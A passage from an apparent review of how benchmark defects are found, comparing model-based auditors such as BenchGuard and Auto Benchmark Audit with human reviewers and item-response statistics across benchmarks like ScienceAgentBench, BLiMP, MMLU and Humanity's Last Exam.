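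Other models make the opposite mistake. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge called AutoTriage investigated agents' failed attempts to determine whether the agent or the task was at fault. Its weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible justifications for the agent's behavior. The best version, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code, agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.83). The difference may depend partly on whose code is being judged, since AutoTriage assessed other agents' work, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

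### How BenchGuard checks a task

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, look for contradictions between the parts of a task. Their system, BenchGuard, gives a model four inputs: the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the computing environment. A single prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Read the instructions and work out what output they require.
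2. Trace the reference solution line by line, and check that it uses the right data, method and format.
3. Trace the grading script, and check that it measures what the instructions ask for and accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. Look for gaps in the instructions. The model ignores anything an agent could discover by opening the files, such as a column name, and reports choices that the agent would have to guess, such as a statistical threshold.
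5. Look for problems in the environment, such as missing software or wrong file paths.
6. Merge duplicates and write the final list of findings.

A finding is one reported defect, and a task can have several. Each finding includes a category, the relevant lines of code and a proposed repair. The model also attaches severity and confidence labels, which Tu and colleagues have not calibrated. An ordinary program runs some fixed checks alongside the model.

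The last phase uses two rules to decide what counts as one finding. The one-fix test treats two reported problems as the same defect if a single repair would resolve both. The split test treats one reported problem as two defects if one could be repaired without the other. For example, in one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the instructions say to analyse a heart recording in `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. A model might report this mismatch twice, as an error in the instructions and as an error in the solution. Correcting the file name in the instructions resolves both, so BenchGuard should report one defect.

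Another task in the same benchmark asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure. The grading script searches the list for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The instructions and the script each look reasonable alone, which may be why several rounds of human review missed the mismatch.

COBA, the pipeline in *AgentSuite* (Suh and colleagues, 2026), applies the same principle to agents that use tools. It combines fixed rules with a model's review to compare the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules. Its verdicts closely match those of expert reviewers, but experts can also miss defects, as nine subject experts did with ScienceAgentBench.

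### How Auto Benchmark Audit checks a task

BenchGuard needs the parts of a task in a fixed arrangement, or a coding agent to find and arrange them. Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, present, builds that preparation into the system so that it can handle many benchmarks:

1. A collecting agent downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper. It writes a program that sorts each task's materials into a standard record.
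2. The judge, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, opens the files with command-line tools and looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading.
3. It rates each fault by imagining five experienced developers who see only the instructions. A minor fault is a gap they could close with deliberate work, although some might choose another reasonable reading. A major fault is one that no amount of expertise would overcome.
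4. It records the evidence, explains how the fault could distort results and suggests a repair.

In static mode, the judge reads only the task's materials. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and their test results, which can reveal problems that appear only when someone runs the task. In either mode, the judge should not flag a task just for being hard if the instructions make clear what success means.

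### Recall and precision against three lists

Wang and colleagues scored ABA against three lists of known defects and compared it with BenchGuard on two of them. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6. A finding is a strict match if it identifies the same root cause as the list, and a partial match if it points to the right area but not the exact defect. The partial figures below include strict matches.

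| Benchmark | System | Recall, strict | Recall, partial | Precision, strict | Precision, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | ABA | 67% (14/21) | 81% (17/21) | 58% | 71% |
| BixBench | ABA | 63% (15/24) | 79% (19/24) | 50% | 71% |
| BixBench | BenchGuard | 54% (13/24) | 79% (19/24) | 39% | 68% |
| ScienceAgentBench | ABA | 83% (10/12) | 92% (11/12) | 41% | 52% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 83% (10/12) | 92% (11/12) | not given | 58% |

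The highest recall figures are the least informative. BenchGuard discovered the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them. A defect that BenchGuard missed could not get onto the list, so recall on this list mainly measures whether one model can find again what the system had already found. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the list as an independent test of recall.

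The BixBench list is better evidence. Experts reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks and revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate defects. They state that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard, although Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, also employs some of BenchGuard's developers. Of the 24 defects, 21 are gaps in the instructions, so the list barely tests whether a judge can find wrong reference solutions and doesn't test whether it can find faulty grading scripts. ABA found two more defects than BenchGuard by strict matching, but that difference is too small to show that ABA is better.

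Recall may well be different for other kinds of defect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) had models compare mathematical problems in ordinary language with their Lean translations. The models reliably noticed explicit mismatches, such as a different definition, but were much worse at judging whether the translation preserved the mathematical meaning. Overall, they had high recall and low precision.

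Counting partial matches can make a judge look far better than it is. Gemini 3.0 Flash, another model that Tu and colleagues tried in BenchGuard, found 23 of the 24 BixBench defects if partial matches count, but only 11 by strict matching. It produced 114 findings for 50 tasks, and a judge that reports that many will at least partially match most real defects. The matching is also generous, because it is done by a model prompted to choose the more favourable label when in doubt. The BenchGuard team manually checked the strict matches behind their headline recall of 83% (20 of 24), which pools the findings of five models.

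### Why an incomplete list understates precision

These precision figures count a finding as correct only if it matches a listed repair, and the list contains only what somebody noticed and chose to repair. One BixBench task asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly, and its reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five of BenchGuard's models reported this, but the experts had not listed it, so the score counts five apparently correct findings as errors.

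On Terminal-Bench 2, ABA produced 24 findings for the tasks on the list, and 14 of them matched strictly, for a precision of 58%. The other ten may be mistakes, or some may be real defects that the maintainers didn't list. If four were real, precision would be 18 / 24 = 75%. The published figure is therefore a lower bound, provided the 14 matches are right. The list was incomplete, because Wang and colleagues used a version of the maintainers' proposal that covered 22 tasks, and the final release repaired 28.

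However, the lower bound for BixBench covers only findings on the 17 tasks that the experts revised. BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 made 31 findings on those tasks and another 35 on the remaining 33. Twelve of the 31 matched strictly, which gives the 39% in the table. If the other 35 were all wrong, precision across the whole benchmark would be 12 / 66 = 18%. Someone who audits a new benchmark doesn't know in advance which tasks are defective, so they need to know the judge's precision across all tasks.

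ABA's Terminal-Bench figure also leaves out findings on tasks outside the proposal, but Wang and colleagues reviewed some of these by hand. ABA flagged 11 such tasks. On the seven it rated as having major faults, 8 of its 11 findings were correct by strict matching, or 9 counting partial matches. Adding these 11 findings to the other 24 gives a strict precision of 22 / 35, or 63%. This is reassuring, though it doesn't cover the four tasks with only minor findings.

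Recall measured against an incomplete list of defects can overstate a judge's recall on the whole benchmark. If maintainers list mainly the obvious defects, a judge will find a larger share of the list than of all the defects in the benchmark.

### Which evidence counts most

Wang and colleagues rank their evidence by how strongly it shows that a defect is real. They give the highest rank to cases where practitioners repaired or abandoned a benchmark without having seen ABA's results, because those practitioners had practical reasons to act. They give lower ranks to lists that researchers compiled to test auditing systems and to their own review of ABA's findings.

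The Terminal-Bench repairs belong at the top of this ranking. Wang and colleagues state that the maintainers developed them independently of ABA, although the maintainers thank Together AI, where several of ABA's developers work, for its help. The other top-ranked case is OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In explaining the decision, OpenAI singled out two tasks, the diagram tool with the hidden function name and the one whose tests covered three issues instead of one. ABA rated both as having major faults. But OpenAI presumably chose especially clear examples, and two tasks are too few to estimate recall.

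For the team's own review, reviewers checked samples of ABA's findings:

| Findings checked | Number | Correct, strict | Correct, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 leading benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

Only this test samples findings without regard to a list, so it gives the most direct estimate of precision. With 56 findings, the margin of error on the 73% is about 12 points either way. Like SPICE's raters, the reviewers saw the judge's answer first, so the figures may be too high. They also didn't examine tasks that ABA had passed, so they couldn't find defects that ABA had missed.

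Running code can replace some of this human judgement. In *Veritas* (2026), a judge reads a task's grading program and writes a solution meant to expose a fault in it. Another model sees only the reported fault and the grading program, and tries to refute the report. The team counts a fault as confirmed only if it shows up in a run. *Veritas* audited 82 grading programs from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate program for each task, and confirmed that 27 of them accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. As with mutants, someone still has to decide whether the solution is wrong.

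### A quarter of 34,285 tasks

Wang and colleagues ran ABA in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. ABA reported at least one major fault in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%), where grading often depends on another model's judgment or on a complicated rubric.

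The true defect rate could be lower than 25.7%, because reviewers applying the strict standard accepted only 73% of the major findings they checked. Those findings came from 12 leading benchmarks, and precision may be quite different in the other benchmarks. ABA reported major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 195 of 200 in ClinBench. One real fault that affects a whole benchmark could produce rates like these, but so could the collecting agent's failure to download something that every task needs.

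In coding, ABA seems to have missed many defects. It audited 500 SWE-bench tasks, apparently the same 500 as in SWE-bench Verified, and reported major faults in 21 and only minor ones in 36. OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests in 75 of the 138 tasks they examined from SWE-bench Verified. Even if all 57 tasks ABA flagged were among those 75, it would have missed 18 of them and rated at most 21 as major. On SWE-bench Pro, ABA reported major faults in 12% of tasks, while OpenAI estimated that about 30% are broken.

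Static mode explains part of the shortfall. On the eight benchmarks that ABA audited in both modes, it also rated as major in static mode only about half of the major problems it found in trajectory mode. The 67% recall on Terminal-Bench 2 came from trajectory mode. In static mode, ABA reported major faults in only 5 of the 89 tasks and minor ones in another 19.

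## Comparing models with human reviewers on questions and answer keys

Researchers can't run an exam question as they would a test suite, so they usually evaluate a model judge by comparing its answers with people's. But people also disagree about questions, and most benchmarks publish only the final label. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) chose datasets that include every person's answer, so they could ask how many people's judgments one model judge is equivalent to.

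### Sentence pairs and the people who judged them

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A benchmark labels one of them acceptable, and a language model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The label is doubtful when native speakers don't see the intended contrast. BLiMP, an English benchmark, labels "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but only half of the people asked preferred the first.

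Tang and Qu used 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs from the Quebec French benchmark QFrBLiMP, each judged by 12 native speakers. They count a label as rejected if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 QFrBLiMP pairs (6.6%). A rejected label isn't always wrong, because speakers of different dialects may disagree or both sentences may be in common use.

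Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each judged every pair in two ways, which made six judges. In forced choice, the model saw both sentences in random order and picked the more natural one, as the people did. Picking the "unacceptable" sentence counted as flagging the pair. In separate ratings, the model scored each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. It flagged the pair if the sentence meant to be acceptable did not score higher. The seventh judge was a majority vote of the three forced-choice judges.

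To compare the judges with people, Tang and Qu built human panels from the same data:

1. They shuffled the people who had judged each pair.
2. The first one, three and five people formed panels. A panel flags a pair if its majority doesn't choose the intended sentence.
3. The remaining people supplied the reference standard for both the panels and the models.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

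If the remaining people weren't held out, a panel would be scored partly against its own votes. The researchers also preregistered their definitions, main measures and decision rules before they had any output from the judges, and again before they scored the models under test, so they couldn't pick whichever rule gave the most striking result.

| Judge | BLiMP agreement | BLiMP recall | BLiMP precision | QFrBLiMP agreement | QFrBLiMP recall | QFrBLiMP precision |
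|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% | 86% | 50% | 22% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% | 91% | 50% | 35% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% | 93% | 49% | 43% |
| Forced choice, single models | 94–95% | 9–20% | 21–36% | 90–91% | 38–46% | 28–33% |
| Forced choice, majority of three | 95% | 11% | 29% | 92% | 39% | 34% |
| Separate ratings | 81–90% | 38–52% | 9–19% | 74–79% | 68–75% | 14–18% |

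On BLiMP, the forced-choice judges agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, yet they found only two to four of the 19 rejected pairs. The base rate again makes agreement misleading, since a judge that always chose the intended sentence would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs.

People are split on most rejected pairs, so anyone picked at random will reject the label on those pairs about half the time. Recall alone is an incomplete basis for comparing one person with the judges, because one person also flags many sound pairs. The published recall and precision imply that one person flags roughly 55 of the 348 pairs, while the single forced-choice judges flag between 5 and 15. On F1, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, one person scores 0.24 and the forced-choice judges 0.15 to 0.22, a much smaller gap than in recall.

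With only 19 rejected pairs, the study couldn't settle its preregistered question of whether the best judge does worse than three people. The best judge, Gemini with separate ratings, had an F1 0.08 lower than theirs, with a 95% interval from 0.30 lower to 0.15 higher. Under the rules set in advance, this counted as a "weak pass". The evidence is firmer under a looser definition, which covers the 50 BLiMP pairs where fewer than three quarters of the people supported the label. The single forced-choice judges found 5 to 14% of these pairs, while one person found 34%. All the forced-choice judges clearly scored below the panel of three.

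The French results are less one-sided. The forced-choice judges found nearly as many rejected pairs as one person did and had a higher F1, but they still did worse than three people. The study doesn't explain why the English results are so different.

Low recall in forced choice can't come from the usual agreement bias, because the judge never sees the label. The models prefer the sentence the benchmark labels acceptable, even where many speakers don't. When Tang and Qu later showed the judges the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, recall on BLiMP rose to between 28% and 40%, but precision fell, and the best F1 was about the same as one person's.

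### Filtering out sound pairs that models find hard

In their second experiment, Tang and Qu measured how deleting every pair that a judge flags changes the benchmark scores of ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used Gemini with separate ratings as their main filter because it had the highest F1 on BLiMP.

The analysis included only pairs whose label most people supported. The tested models were right 18.9 percentage points less often on pairs the filter flagged than on pairs it passed (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Their accuracy was lower on flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of a judge and a tested model. In one French pair about a painter's use of oil, acrylic and watercolour, 11 of the 12 native speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums". All seven judges flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums".

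Deleting the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, 341 of which were sound, and kept 27 of the 112 rejected pairs. Models scored 3.4 points higher on the resulting version than on one filtered by people's answers. On BLiMP, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, models averaged the same score on both versions.

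One explanation is that the judge and the tested models learned from similar text and so prefer the same sentences. But people also flag hard pairs, and a check that Tang and Qu added later shows how much of the gap this could explain:

| Who flagged the pair | Share of sound pairs flagged | Extra difficulty for tested models |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 11% | 13.7 points |
| Three people | 6% | 21.7 points |
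| Main model filter | 19% | 19.5 points |
| Forced choice, single models | 5–6% | 27.5–30.4 points |
| Forced choice, majority of three | 4% | 32.2 points |

(The main filter's figure differs slightly from 18.9 because this check scores everyone against held-out people.) Much of the gap would therefore appear with human reviewers too. The fairest comparison is between three people and the forced-choice judges, which flag similar shares of the sound pairs. The pairs the models flag are 6 to 11 points harder than those the people flag, a statistically clear difference for three of the four judges. The study shows that the judges' flags and the tested models' errors coincide, but it doesn't test whether shared training text is the cause.

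A replication in Dutch translated the prompts but kept the filter, the tested models and the decision rules. Unlike in the original study, each person had rated single sentences from the 756 pairs on a 7-point scale, without seeing the other half of the pair. Flagged sound pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points (95% interval 5.4 to 21.1), and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. The evidence that models are more prone than people to flag harder sound pairs was weaker. Pairs flagged by a single person were 8.5 points harder, and only one of the seven judges clearly exceeded that.

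Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the tested models. In English and French, at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. Filtering mainly distorts the scores, making models look closer to human usage than they are. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged test pairs to people instead of deleting them, and reporting recall on the test pairs that people reject. Their comparison resembles the alternative annotator test, which measures whether a model matches a group of annotators as well as a member of that group does.

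### Unclear questions and wrong keys

A reviewer can check the key to a minimal pair using only their own sense of the language. In an ordinary exam, a reviewer can often see that a question is badly written by reading it, but usually has to solve it to find out that the key is wrong. A judge may be good at spotting badly written questions but poor at finding wrong keys.

Gema and colleagues checked questions separately from answer keys when they rechecked a sample of the MMLU exam to build MMLU-Redux. Their reviewers first decided whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the answer key matched it. Where they could, they also looked up the original source. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled questions had an error. About a third had a wrong key, and about one in seven was unclear. Three reviewers compared their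 verdicts in five of the subjects with many errors, and their agreement on whether a question was defective ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 1.0. OpenAI's annotators agreed much less about test suites, which suggests that exam questions are easier to agree on.

The team then tried four models from 2024 as judges, with the simple instruction to label each question "ok" or "not ok". Besides F1, they reported F2, which gives recall more weight:

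F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Claude 3 Opus did best:

| Instructions to Claude 3 Opus | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27% | 27 | 28 |
| Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 49% | 24 | 40 |
| Plain instruction with five Wikipedia paragraphs | 83% | 29 | 42 |

The Wikipedia paragraphs tripled the judge's recall but hardly changed its F1, so it must have raised many more false flags. More than 9% of the sampled questions were defective, so flagging every question in the sample would have given an F2 of about 33. All four models are now far out of date. The scores also don't separate unclear questions from wrong answer keys, although the human labels would have allowed it.

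One of the 14 studies reviewed in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reports results by type of flaw. Experts had found 44 flaws in 43 dental questions. GPT-4 found all 7 duplicates, but only 1 of the 6 wrong or missing answers and 1 of the 23 off-topic questions. Every question in the set was flawed, so we don't know how often GPT-4 would wrongly flag a sound one.

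SAQUET, a tool that combines simple rules with a language model, shows a similar pattern. It always recognised blanks in the middle of a question, which are visible in the text, but its F1 for detecting questions with more than one correct answer ranged from 0 to 0.46 across subjects. Its overall accuracy of 94% doesn't reflect this weakness. Moore and Diana calculate that a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 93%.

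Models can also help find wrong keys by answering the questions themselves. In a clinical pharmacology study in the same review, a question was flagged when two models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. This method caught 35% of the problem questions and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. With answers from more models, one can also look for questions that nearly all of them miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys in a statistics exam this way.

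### Nineteen rules for writing questions

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, concentrate on how questions are written. Their judge applies 19 rules that educators have used for two decades, such as giving exactly one right answer, making the wrong options plausible and avoiding vague words. Each rule has its own prompt, with a definition and six examples. (BenchMarker also looks for questions that appear online, and for questions that a model can answer from the options alone.)

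The team tested 23 models on two sets of human labels, where each label says whether one question breaks one rule. The first set covers questions from machine-learning benchmarks, and the second covers university exams. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge of writing flaws on the first set, the published accuracy and F1 make it possible to estimate recall and the false-flag rate:

| | Machine-learning benchmarks | University exams |
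|---|---|---|
| Labels marked as flawed | 26% | about 8% |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 86% |
| Raw agreement if it never flagged | 74% | 93% |
| Recall, estimated | 67% | 60% |
| False-flag rate, estimated | 13% | 12% |

F1 dropped on educational material mostly because flaws were much rarer in the exams. The judge's recall was only a little lower there, and its false-flag rate was about the same. This difference in prevalence is partly due to how the team assembled the first set. For each benchmark, they picked some questions that GPT-5 had flagged and some that it had not. This selection may also inflate the judges' recall, since flaws that GPT-5 misses were less likely to get into the set.

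A false-flag rate of 12% is a serious problem when a judge applies 19 rules to each question, because a flawless question would collect about two false flags on average (19 × 0.12 = 2.3). Educators call a question unacceptable if it has two or more violations, and Balepur and colleagues estimate that in 7 of 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions have that many. The final version of their judge uses the best model for each rule, so it probably raises fewer false flags than Gemini alone, but their estimates don't correct for false flags.

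Models scored an average of 75% on questions with two or more flags and 83% on the rest. Deleting the flagged questions also changed the models' ranking slightly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth place, though it came third in random selections of the same size. Balepur and colleagues argue that poor writing lowers scores. But as with the French sentence pairs, the judge may also be flagging questions that are hard for other reasons, and the study has no repaired versions to compare them with.

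MMLU-Redux deals with wrong keys in MMLU, but its questions break the same share of writing rules (12%). Models scored slightly higher on it than on the original (81% against 79%), as one would expect with fewer wrong keys. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, added wrong options written by language models, which made questions with more than one correct answer more common. BenchMarker flagged this defect in 22% of its questions, up from 10%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the key is "zero". A model had added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a model can choose a correct answer and still lose the point.

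Asking models to repair questions had similar side effects. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B were given BenchMarker's list of flaws and rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flags fell from 97% to between 64 and 68%, but 56 to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. Some of the new flaws may not be real, because the same fallible judge counted flaws before and after, and each rewrite gave it another 19 chances to raise a false flag. Someone would have to read a sample of the rewrites to estimate how many are real.

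### QIMMA's two-model screen

*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes QIMMA, a collection of Arabic benchmarks whose questions are checked by both models and people. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, each score every question on ten criteria, giving one point for each criterion it meets. The criteria include spelling, clarity and whether the keyed answer is correct. If either model gives a question fewer than 7 points, or the two disagree significantly, native Arabic speakers review it and make the final decision.

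This procedure removed 588 of about 52,200 questions, or 1.1%. Of these, 436 came from ArabicMMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions. Some ArabicMMLU subjects lost more than 80% of their questions, and AlQadi and colleagues suspect that the source material for those subjects had been badly processed. The defects included unreadable text, missing answers and references to missing tables. Reviewers also objected to questions that treated a stereotype about a whole population as the correct answer, which better wording or a new key would not fix.

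Adding the ten points together makes the screen poor at catching wrong keys. A clear, well-spelled question with the wrong key would fail the criterion on whether the answer fits the question, and probably the one on factual accuracy. Even if it lost both points, it would score 8 and pass unless the two models disagreed. The prompt also tells the models to award the point for factual accuracy when they are unsure. A low removal rate is therefore poor evidence that the remaining keys are right. Sending every suspected wrong key to a reviewer, whatever the total score, would avoid this problem.

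AlQadi and colleagues don't report how many questions the models flagged for review, so the share of flags that people upheld is unknown. They also don't describe a human check of questions that passed the screen, which is needed to estimate recall.

### Expert audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answer keys are hardest to find when few people can answer the question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions meant to be difficult even for experts. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers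 conflicted with published research. The exam's makers then checked the answers themselves and reported 18% or 25%, depending on how they counted disagreement among experts.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit that covered all 2,500 questions and examined the question, the final answer and the worked solution separately. In the first stage, outside experts reviewed each question, and several models each tried to solve it eight times. Internal experts then looked at both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive reasons to think that the wording and the key were right. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable. Models also suggested repairs, and the internal experts chose the final version.

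| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 (27%) |
| Repaired | 1,143 (46%) |
| Still uncertain | 689 (28%) |

These figures don't mean that 73% of the exam is defective, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in grading, and the uncertain questions may well be sound.

In some subjects, wrong keys were much more common than bad wording. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, more than 92% were clearly stated, but 37% had a wrong key. Biology and medicine were similar. In one medical question, the key put the damage that causes an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brain. A chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so its conditions contradicted one another and no key could have been right. In physics, only 30% of the failed questions were clearly stated, and the reviewers couldn't settle most of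 the others.

Zhai and colleagues used the models only to flag questions that might be faulty. If several strong models all missed a question, experts might look at it again, but agreement among the models didn't prove that the key was right. This division of labour is sensible, but Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the experts confirmed a suspected fault or how many wrong keys the models failed to flag. We therefore can't tell from the audit how good the models would be as judges, even though experts and models worked on the same questions.

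After the repairs, the tested models' scores on questions whose wording or key had changed rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the original errors had held the scores down, which probably explains most of the gain. But models had helped pick out suspicious questions and proposed some of the repairs, so the process was likely to catch wrong keys that contradicted the models' answers and miss those that matched a mistake the models share.

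## Using many models' answer patterns as an independent check

A table of which models got which questions right is enough to identify suspect questions, without anyone reading them. Models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should get a sound question right more often than models that do badly. If the strong models fail and the weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Exam designers have used this check on human test takers for decades.

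### A wrong key among three questions

Suppose six models have taken a long multiple-choice exam. The table shows each model's results on three of the questions (1 means right according to the answer key) and its score on the rest of the exam. The key is wrong for question 3.

| Model | Score on the rest | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 85 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
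| C | 75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 45 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with the rest | | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.62 |

The last row is the item–total correlation. If *x* is a model's result on the item and *s* is its score, with averages x̄ and s̄, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

For question 3 this gives −30 / √(1.33 × 1,750) = −0.62. The score usually leaves out the item, as it does here and in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), because otherwise the item would partly correlate with itself.

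Models A, B and C chose the correct answer to question 3, D and F happened to choose the wrong option marked as correct in the key, and E chose something else. With the right key, the results for A to F would be 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the correlation would be 0.88. But six models are too few to rely on. Even if every pair of models were equally likely to be the two that passed, the correlation would be −0.62 or lower for 2 of the 15 possible pairs.

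### The two-parameter model

Item response theory describes the same pattern with a curve. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability θ gets an item right with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a* measures how steeply that chance rises with ability. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, a model with ability 1 passes 73% of the time and one with ability −1 passes 27%. If *a* is 3 instead, the figures are 95% and 5%.

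An item with a wrong key needs a negative discrimination, *a*, so that the chance of being marked correct falls as ability rises. However, researchers often allow only positive values. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) did this when fitting the formula to 1,000 models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. With that restriction, a wrong key tends to show up as a discrimination near zero or an extreme difficulty.

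These numbers depend on the group of models used to calculate them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the SWE-bench Verified tasks that no longer separate the ten best agents have a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the tasks that do (1.82), because the first group still separates old agents from new ones.

### Fifty suspicious questions from each benchmark

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models on each. It starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, the benchmark measures a single ability, and models with more of that ability are more likely to pass any item. Results on two items then can't be negatively correlated across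 models, so a negative correlation is evidence that an item is flawed.

This check can use the item–total correlation and two statistics that compare an item with every other item. Tetrachoric correlation assumes that an answer is right when a hidden continuous score reaches a threshold, and estimates how strongly two items' hidden scores are correlated. Item scalability adds up an item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

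The team first tested the three statistics on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Vendrow and colleagues had labeled 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found invalid questions faster than simpler measures of disagreement among models. But each missed some that another found, and invalid questions became rarer further down each statistic's ranking.

Experts then reviewed the 50 questions in each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. In the highest of nine results, they judged 42 of the 50 (84%) to be flawed, but that figure depends on what they counted as a flaw. For example, one question asks for the factors of 36 − 9x², and the key gives the fully factored form, 9(2 − x)(2 + x). The experts called the key incorrect because two other options also multiply out to the right expression, but many teachers would accept the key. The experts also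 knew the questions had been flagged, which may have made them quicker to find fault.

Precision on GSM8K rose as the team added more models and drew them from more organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### The judge with 98% precision

Truong and colleagues also tried a language model judge as a first reviewer, because a correlation doesn't show what is wrong with a question. They gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the answer key, and several models' graded answers. They asked it to solve the problem, compare its answer with the key, look for ambiguous wording, and then check whether the grading program had rejected a correct answer.

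They tried this on the first 100 GSM8K questions and report a precision of 98%. People found about 30 of the questions invalid, and the published percentages correspond to 28 grading faults, one ambiguous question and one wrong answer key. In a typical grading fault, the correct total for an ice cream purchase is 7 dollars, and the grading program accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00".

The 98% can't be the precision of a single run on these questions. With 30 invalid questions, a judge that raises no false flags has a precision of 100%, and one false flag lowers it to at most 30/31, or about 97%. The figure may be an average over several runs, or it may mean that 98 of the 100 verdicts were right. In the second case, the judge found at least 28 of the 30 invalid questions, but its two mistakes could have been the wrong key and the ambiguous question. We can therefore learn almost nothing from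 the result about how well the judge finds either defect.

Grading faults were also unusually easy to find here, because the prompt describes them and includes two examples, and the judge can see the rejected answer next to the key. GSM8K is simple enough for o1 to solve, so the judge could check keys by doing the arithmetic, which wouldn't work on an exam it can't pass. There is also some doubt about the human labels, which mark only two of the 100 questions as ambiguous or having a wrong key, when the rate in Vendrow and colleagues' labels would give about nine.

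### Fitting a ceiling to each item

Land and Bikel, whose May 2026 audit traced bad labels to their sources, used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. About 70% of the items ask which of several responses to a prompt is best. The others are multiple-choice questions, mostly in mathematics. Their formula has two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, and the ceiling *d* is the same chance for a very strong model. For a sound item, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit a curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, which makes the curve fall towards zero as ability rises. They flag the item if the falling curve fits better.

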